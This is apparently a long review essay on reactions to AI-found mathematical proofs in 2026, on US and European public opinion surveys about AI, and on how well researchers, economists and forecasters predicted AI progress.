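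Marcus's argument about checking is much stronger. Lean can check whether a step is sound, so an AI system can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. The system could also build on more than two million lines of checked mathematics in Mathlib. Biology and business have nothing like this. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, agrees that a shortage of proofs almost never holds up biology, but expects physics to benefit soon.

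But Marcus exaggerates Lean's role when he calls it a "symbolic AI solving system". Lean mainly checks proofs rather than finding them. More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without any Lean code, and three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error. AI therefore seems able to find proofs without a published formal check, but less reliably.

Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else. Buckmaster (2026) had made the same comparison in September, in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, but to convey how profoundly mathematics was changing. Marcus's comparison is doubtful as a prediction that the ability won't carry over to other fields, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that it would carry over to hacking.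 He said in Green's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, published on October 27, that breaking into a secure server is "quite similar to solving a difficult math problem", and he saw a serious risk of a major outage, of the internet or of American banking, in the next year or so.

These arguments were consistent with what Marcus had said before. In May, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026), he had called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" while advising readers to "always read the fine print". He now said his 2024 prediction was that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other domains. That looks right so far, and it is more useful than his 2022 claim about a wall. But it only ranks the fields, so it would have been just as correct if AI had made slow progress in mathematics and none anywhere else.

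Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, also from 2024, is about how far AI will get. One of its four hardest tasks is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. By November 2026 Anthropic had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of code. The company Axiom had announced the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is famously enormous, although according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all the definitions in Axiom's version. The bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, so neither result settles the task, but they make it look feasible by the end of 2027. Marcus could still win the bet if AI completes this task.

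### Proof and understanding

Most of the mathematicians who protested that autumn accepted that AI could prove hard theorems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The declaration says that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objects that the companies and mathematicians want different things.

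In October, Tao told Green that AI "can produce answers to questions, without any understanding of where the answers come from", but that much of the value for mathematicians lies in working the answer out. In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a summary of his October 9 lecture, he blamed the current state of the field on too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems. He wanted AI tools that would sustain the mathematical community and the understanding it provides.

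OpenAI's October papers gave this complaint some force. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's proof of it "impossible to read" without help from AI. The proof cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She also said that it introduced "a completely new bizarre code", and thought people had a lot to learn from it. Huiberts (2026) argued in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit the rest. By that standard, OpenAI's papers were bad, and a journal would have sent them back. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI could address it by writing the papers better.

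The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) went further and objected to the work itself: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, even a hated corporation, and that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had access to the same abilities. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that reactions to the release ranged from excitement to frustration.

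Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who both work on the philosophy of mathematics, disputed the word "proof". In De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. A proof is special because it gives you a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. You can, in principle, go through it yourself.
2. For that, people must be able to understand it and share it with one another.
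3. Mathematicians have treated formal proofs, which a machine can check, as the ideal, because ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes.
4. AI can now produce formal proofs that nobody understands. Mathematicians should therefore reconsider the ideal and require understanding as well as correctness.

The first step is open to question. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another for results outside their own specialties, and it isn't obvious that several independent checkers deserve less trust than a few tired referees. There is also a precedent in the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any flat map. The proof relied on a computer to go through more cases than people could check by hand. Many mathematicians disliked it, but they came to accept the theorem as proved.

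Mathematicians also disagree about what they want from a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". For that purpose, 17 million checked lines are better than an elegant argument with a hidden gap. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, accepts that machines will produce proofs without understanding. He proposes that people get academic credit for compelling explanations, much as they used to for proving open problems.

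If De Toffoli and Duede are right about what "proof" means, the Riemann hypothesis had no proof on November 20, but the same argument could later become one without any changes. That may happen soon. By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three companies' AI systems. The draft still rests on 13 assumptions that it does not prove outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, while Defector reported in early December that some Fields medalists were starting to understand them.

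Sébastien Bubeck anticipated this argument in 2023, when he imagined GPT-5 proving the hypothesis in Lean. The capability claim doesn't depend on what mathematicians decide, because an AI system that finds a correct proof has shown that it can find proofs, even if people don't yet know what to do with them.

### Yudkowsky's canary

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same equipment might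 soon produce uranium that is.

Naming the problem in advance does matter. After the earlier results, a skeptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Nobody could have chosen the Riemann hypothesis for suiting AI, because it was already the most famous of them long before AI could attempt it.

The inference from mathematics to AI research is weaker. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that the methods work where a computer can test the result, but disagree about how much of the important work is like that. Some AI research can be tested quickly. A computer can time a training program in minutes, much as con-leche checked the entire Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. But researchers may need weeks and a great many chips to test a new idea for training large models, and the result may be open to interpretation. The proof is a reason to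 expect faster progress on work that a computer can test quickly, where AI was already strong, but it gives little information about work that is slow to test or hard to judge.

Aaronson was less specific. In the title of his November post, he mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots", and he asked how much longer anything that people take for granted would last. He also recalled that when Moshkovitz wanted to deal with a water leak at home, he told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement and the end of the known world within 12 to 18 months. She answered that they should still fix the leak. Aaronson gave no probability of his own, but the longer of those estimates runs to May 2028.

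## What the public believed, 2021 to 2026

The people who argued over the Riemann proof follow AI closely, many of them for a living. The best record of what other Americans thought comes from a question that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked US adults six times since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) give the percentages who were more concerned:

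| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the increase came between the second and third surveys, when the total rose 14 points in less than eight months. Since then it has moved by no more than two points, which could easily be sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question had slightly different wording, which referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. Pew has used the present wording since December 2022, so the change can't explain the jump.

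ChatGPT was about two weeks old at the time of the December 2022 survey. By the following summer, OpenAI had released GPT-4, thousands of people were arguing about the pause letter, and Hinton had left Google to warn of the dangers. Because these events came within months of each other, the surveys can't show whether people were reacting to the products, the warnings or the news coverage. Between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, the time horizons of the best models grew from minutes to many hours, but the share of concerned adults was 52% both times, so public concern does not simply follow what the best models can do.

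Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The figures for each age group are less exact because the samples are much smaller, but concern among the young rose by eight points in each of the last two surveys. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful group in 2021, when 25% said they were more excited than concerned. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11%. Their change of mood coincided with weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI and with heavy publicity about it, but the survey question doesn't cover people's reasons.

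The public also became more pessimistic about jobs after 2023. Pew asked what AI would do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share answering "fewer jobs" rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs.

Meanwhile, 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, according to *Human Purpose in Peril*, a report from Elon University (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). Overall concern barely changed over roughly the same period.

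### Concern is not belief in ability

People can be "more concerned than excited" about AI for opposite reasons. An accountant may worry because AI seems close to doing accounting well, and a patient because a hospital might rely on software that makes things up. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that people mainly fear that AI will weaken human abilities and that nobody can control it. The first fear makes sense only if AI is good enough for people to depend on. The second could apply to a system that is too powerful or one that is merely unreliable.

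A survey for Anthropic (2026) comes closer to measuring belief in ability. In November and December 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over how well AI could perform each of 14 workplace tasks "today". 75% said it could do research at least as well as a person, and 44% said the same of service and support, the lowest-rated task. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for the tasks they rated AI best at, such as research. At least a fifth must therefore think AI does research at least as well as a person and still not want it involved in theirs. A poll on their feelings about AI might make these people look like skeptics, even though they don't doubt its capability.

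Job loss was the most common fear in the same survey. It worried 70% of people who never used AI, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Anthropic suggests that experience may build useful skills or reveal the technology's limits. But people who fear AI may also avoid it, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether the fear or the lack of use came first.

Few members of the public think about AI in terms of time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked about them. When the survey began, the best model succeeded 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast was that this horizon would reach 3 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in 2037.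 The median forecast for 8 hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The public's two answers imply that the horizon would double within about eight months and then take another decade to grow less than threefold. If it kept doubling every four months, about the pace METR was then measuring, it would grow from 3 hours to 8 in roughly half a year. The two medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no one person believed both, but the public as a whole was evidently not extending a trend.

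Other surveys suggest that people expect better AI without expecting it to change everything. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes one, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, in which 401 members of the public, like the economists and AI experts surveyed, expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the Swedish public considered transformative developments unlikely. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later than others did.

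### Anthropic's staff and the rest of the country

The most direct comparison between the public and people who build AI comes from Anthropic, an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how US adults and Anthropic's own employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll. Both groups were asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, regardless of whether any firm would use it. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

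The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030, and about how much time it saves:

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | more than half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
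| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every adult thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had a 45% chance, all of them might answer no. The published figures also leave out adults who answered "don't know". According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, between 12% and 21% of adults gave that answer, depending on the question. Counting them, between 31% and 34% of all adults expected the discovery. Employees had no "don't know" option but could skip questions.

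The figures for people's own jobs exaggerate the disagreement about AI. Many of Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while American workers include nurses, drivers and roofers. A programmer and a roofer could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers about their own work. But the gap was 52 points even on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, which is the same event for everyone.

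Sacher and colleagues found that, among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers therefore think the groups disagree because they have had different experiences of what AI can do, and doubt that they have different theories of the labor market. Employees do use the newest models every day, but people who already expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. A single survey of one company's staff can't distinguish the effect of working there from the beliefs that people brought with them. Surveying new employees when they arrive and again a year later would help.

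The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median result was American economic growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the public and 17.1% for the employees. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual rate. These numbers depend heavily on the model, which turns beliefs about tasks and time savings into growth, so they shouldn't be read as the forecasts people would give if asked about GDP.

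Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24. Most results hardly changed, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result nine days before the second survey began. The announcement may have contributed to the increase, but Morning Consult did not ask respondents whether they had heard of it. Both surveys also used a panel of volunteers, which may not represent people who spend little time online.

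### Pace, jobs and other countries

By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was developing too quickly. A YouGov poll that month found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

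The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of respondents called AI development too fast in 2023, compared with the 64% in the AP-NORC poll. But 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% said "too fast" in the AIMS survey and about 66% in the AP-NORC poll. Excluding uncertain respondents therefore removes most of the apparent increase, which is consistent with Pew's finding that overall concern changed little after 2023.

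On balance, Americans expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the research company CivicScience. People who agreed that AI would speed up growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who disagreed that it would create more jobs outnumbered those who agreed by about 30 points. Anyone who expects both faster growth and fewer jobs must think AI works well enough to replace people, though those who gave both negative answers might think it is overrated.

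AI experts were less pessimistic about employment than the public. According to figures compiled in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 64% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 19% of experts expected more jobs and 33% expected little change. In medicine, 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. People who think highly of AI's abilities therefore don't always expect mass unemployment. They may expect the economy to create new work, as it has after earlier inventions.

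People in continental Europe were less negative about AI than Americans and Britons. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in the seven continental countries. Many continental Europeans took neither side. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know.

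Mandate found that 47% of Americans used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% in the Elon University survey. The two surveys used different samples, and people may disagree about what counts as using a chatbot or a language model now that so many other products include one. Only 37% of Britons used a chatbot weekly, compared with 65% of Spaniards. Dessewffy attributes the low Anglo-American figures to skepticism. He also suggests that Europeans are calmer because they have not yet lost jobs to AI, although French firms had by then cut their hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, much as American firms had.

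Europeans may share Americans' pessimism about AI's effect on jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and found similar results in all three countries. In the group that had read nothing about AI beforehand, 66% expected it to reduce employment. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three possible answers.

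The Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports that some experts also attribute this skepticism partly to the lack of a clear public vision of AI's benefits. They contrast the United States with China, Japan and India, where governments tie AI to solving national problems. The explanation fits China better than Japan. In Stanford HAI's comparison of more than 30 countries, people in China were among the most optimistic, while people in Japan were among the least likely to agree with statements about understanding AI, trusting it or being excited by it.

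### Experiments on changing people's minds

Polls can't show whether forecasts or demonstrations change anyone's beliefs, because the people who read forecasts or try new products differ from those who don't. To test for an effect, researchers randomly assign what each person sees.

In a study described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about losing jobs to technology. But earlier dates generally did not cause more concern than later ones, and none of the forecasts changed support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

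The most distant date, 2060, caused the most worry. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the group that read nothing. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. The result could also be due to chance, because two groups with nearly the same level of worry can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. The experiment took place in March 2024, before most people had seen an AI agent do anything useful, and each person read at most one short text. It is good evidence that simply announcing an early date did little to alarm Americans at the time, but it doesn't show how they would respond to years of such announcements or to one from a forecaster they trusted.

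Using AI made people friendlier toward it in a July 2023 experiment described in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The researchers gave 1,041 working-age Britons with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs than the rest. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They also moved to the left on social policy, perhaps because they expected others to need help.

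This supports part of what Anthropic's survey suggested, that experience with AI makes people view it more favorably, and that the gap between users and non-users is not only due to worried people staying away. But the session in Britain did not make participants feel more secure in their jobs. It also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT as an assistant, and people who watch an agent finish a whole project may conclude something different.

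An experiment by Anelli and colleagues in 2025 was closer to that situation. According to Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model performing the task they did most often in their occupation. The videos affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. So what people learn from a demonstration may depend on whether they see AI helping them or doing their job. Nobody has yet compared the two with the same participants and the same model.

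Battiston and colleagues tested political arguments instead of demonstrations. Some participants read a speech by an imaginary politician who promised to protect workers from AI. That speech raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, while one promising productivity and new jobs lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also offered everyone a choice of real petitions to sign. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Survey answers about AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how much people would do about it.

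The largest change of opinion came at a Harvard event where the audience heard a talk and then a discussion about whether AI could destroy humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. An hour or more of argument may well persuade people more than reading a paragraph that gives a date. But the study had no comparison group, everyone had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The researchers would have to ask the same people again months later to learn whether the change lasted.

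## What researchers, economists and forecasters predicted, and how well

Researchers, economists and professional forecasters have made predictions about AI with dates and probabilities, whereas pollsters mostly ask the public how it feels about AI. Some of those predictions have since proved right or wrong.

### Two dates for human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about the future. About 15% (2,778 people) responded.

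The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060, which had moved by only one year since 2016. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but that doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because researchers from the two original venues gave much the same answers as the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the more likely cause, since both came out between the two surveys. However, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of just one year, and 11 of them moved later.

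Other respondents said when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their date was almost 70 years later:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much, but they suggest some possible reasons. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. These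 respondents may also have pictured more physical work, or assumed that firms had to adopt the machines, although the question said to ignore adoption. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

The method of combining the answers magnifies such differences. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. For occupations, the average probability rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year. If a change in wording made people 5 points less confident, the 50% date would move by about ten years. For tasks, the average probability rises by about two points a year, so the same drop would move the date by only two or three years.

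The format of the question affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. On the question about tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34 years away.

The survey's forecasts for mathematics have already failed. Respondents expected to wait 27 years, until 2050, before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis after three years. Alpöge's guidance may mean the proof doesn't fully count, but it hardly explains why the proof came 24 years early. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematics more often than any other field. AI has since made some of its fastest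 progress there. The researchers may have chosen their own field because they knew its difficulties best.

### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025, AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of 475 people in the field (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, although the headline mentions only language models. The 76% may not refer to all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning.

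This opinion is hard to score because the question gave no date and people can disagree about what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only months before the report came out. A skeptic could call o1's training on checkable problems a new method, in which case later progress doesn't count against the 76%, while an optimist could call o1 the same kind of network with more computation.

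Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on the explicit rules and logic that Marcus favors. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against this, since neural networks found them, although a symbolic program often checked the steps.

Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents worked at universities, which may have tilted the result toward skepticism. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities doubted explosive growth in AI abilities more than those at the leading companies did. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems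 with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview seven months after the interviews.

Knowing how AI works also doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes experts' lack of a track record in predicting AGI as the most important limitation of expert surveys. The best available substitute is their record on shorter-term forecasts.

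### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are known. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened:

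| What the question was about | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they still did poorly on the Olympiad question, where their Brier score was 0.84, not much better than the superforecasters' 0.95. The four misses are also not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

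The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and the experts 600,000.

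In both AI and climate, the experts expected technology to move faster than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors such rules, but the no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

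### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", forecast the next five years as a story, with each year following from the one before. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be for a model that predicts text. First it would become a chatbot. Then it would write "notes to self" to reach better answers, and after that several models would work together and review one another's output. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and people now call them agent frameworks. The story also had AI assistants finally arriving in 2026.

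He expected developers to train language models on negotiation games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, code and web research. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI-written propaganda to divide Americans into political camps with separate versions of the internet. But he disputes that he generally expects too much. His essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the real number is in the billions.

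In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of the essay's statements about 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that was right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

The grading took about an hour and relied mainly on intuition. Some of the statements were very vague, such as "The hype is building." The grader listed a more definite prediction, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, among the most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

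The essay's record is still remarkable, but readers mainly look back at old forecasts that came true, and nobody has graded a representative sample of what people wrote about AI in 2021. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her trust in AI 2027. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and pointed out that the newer scenario involves more technological changes in a row.

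### Fast benchmarks and a distant AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
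- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting it. Counting the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, their overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. On a straight line between the last two dates, that happens around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is well after 2050.

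The same experts expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2030. This can be consistent with AGI in 2050, partly because, under the AGI definition, a single occupation that AI hasn't mastered is enough to delay it. If there were 20 occupations and AI had an independent 95% chance of mastering each one by a certain date, its chance of mastering all of them would be only 36%. The real chances are not independent, since a better model helps with many occupations at once, but the chance of mastering all of them can never exceed the chance of mastering the hardest one.

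The other reason is that forecasters disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expected it to take several decades. Erdil could agree with Lifland about next year's scores and still think that they are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

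Epoch AI's article analyzes a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of a project called AI Digest, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
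| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those in the tournament had, though they were looking only a year ahead and some of them already knew o3's scores. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were among the most optimistic forecasters, with half of them expecting machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. The starting figure they were given was out of date and too low, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only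 about $19 billion. They also overestimated how worried the public would be, as AI 2027 did.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
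- **Moderate.** It can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid.** It surpasses people at most mental and physical work, including writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

On average, the economists gave the moderate level a 47% chance and the rapid level 14%. The AI experts' combined figure for the two was also about 61%. Respondents had no option below "slow", which may have pushed their answers toward the middle. Judging by METR's November time horizons, AI may already have reached the software part of the slow level. But METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and Karger and colleagues count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

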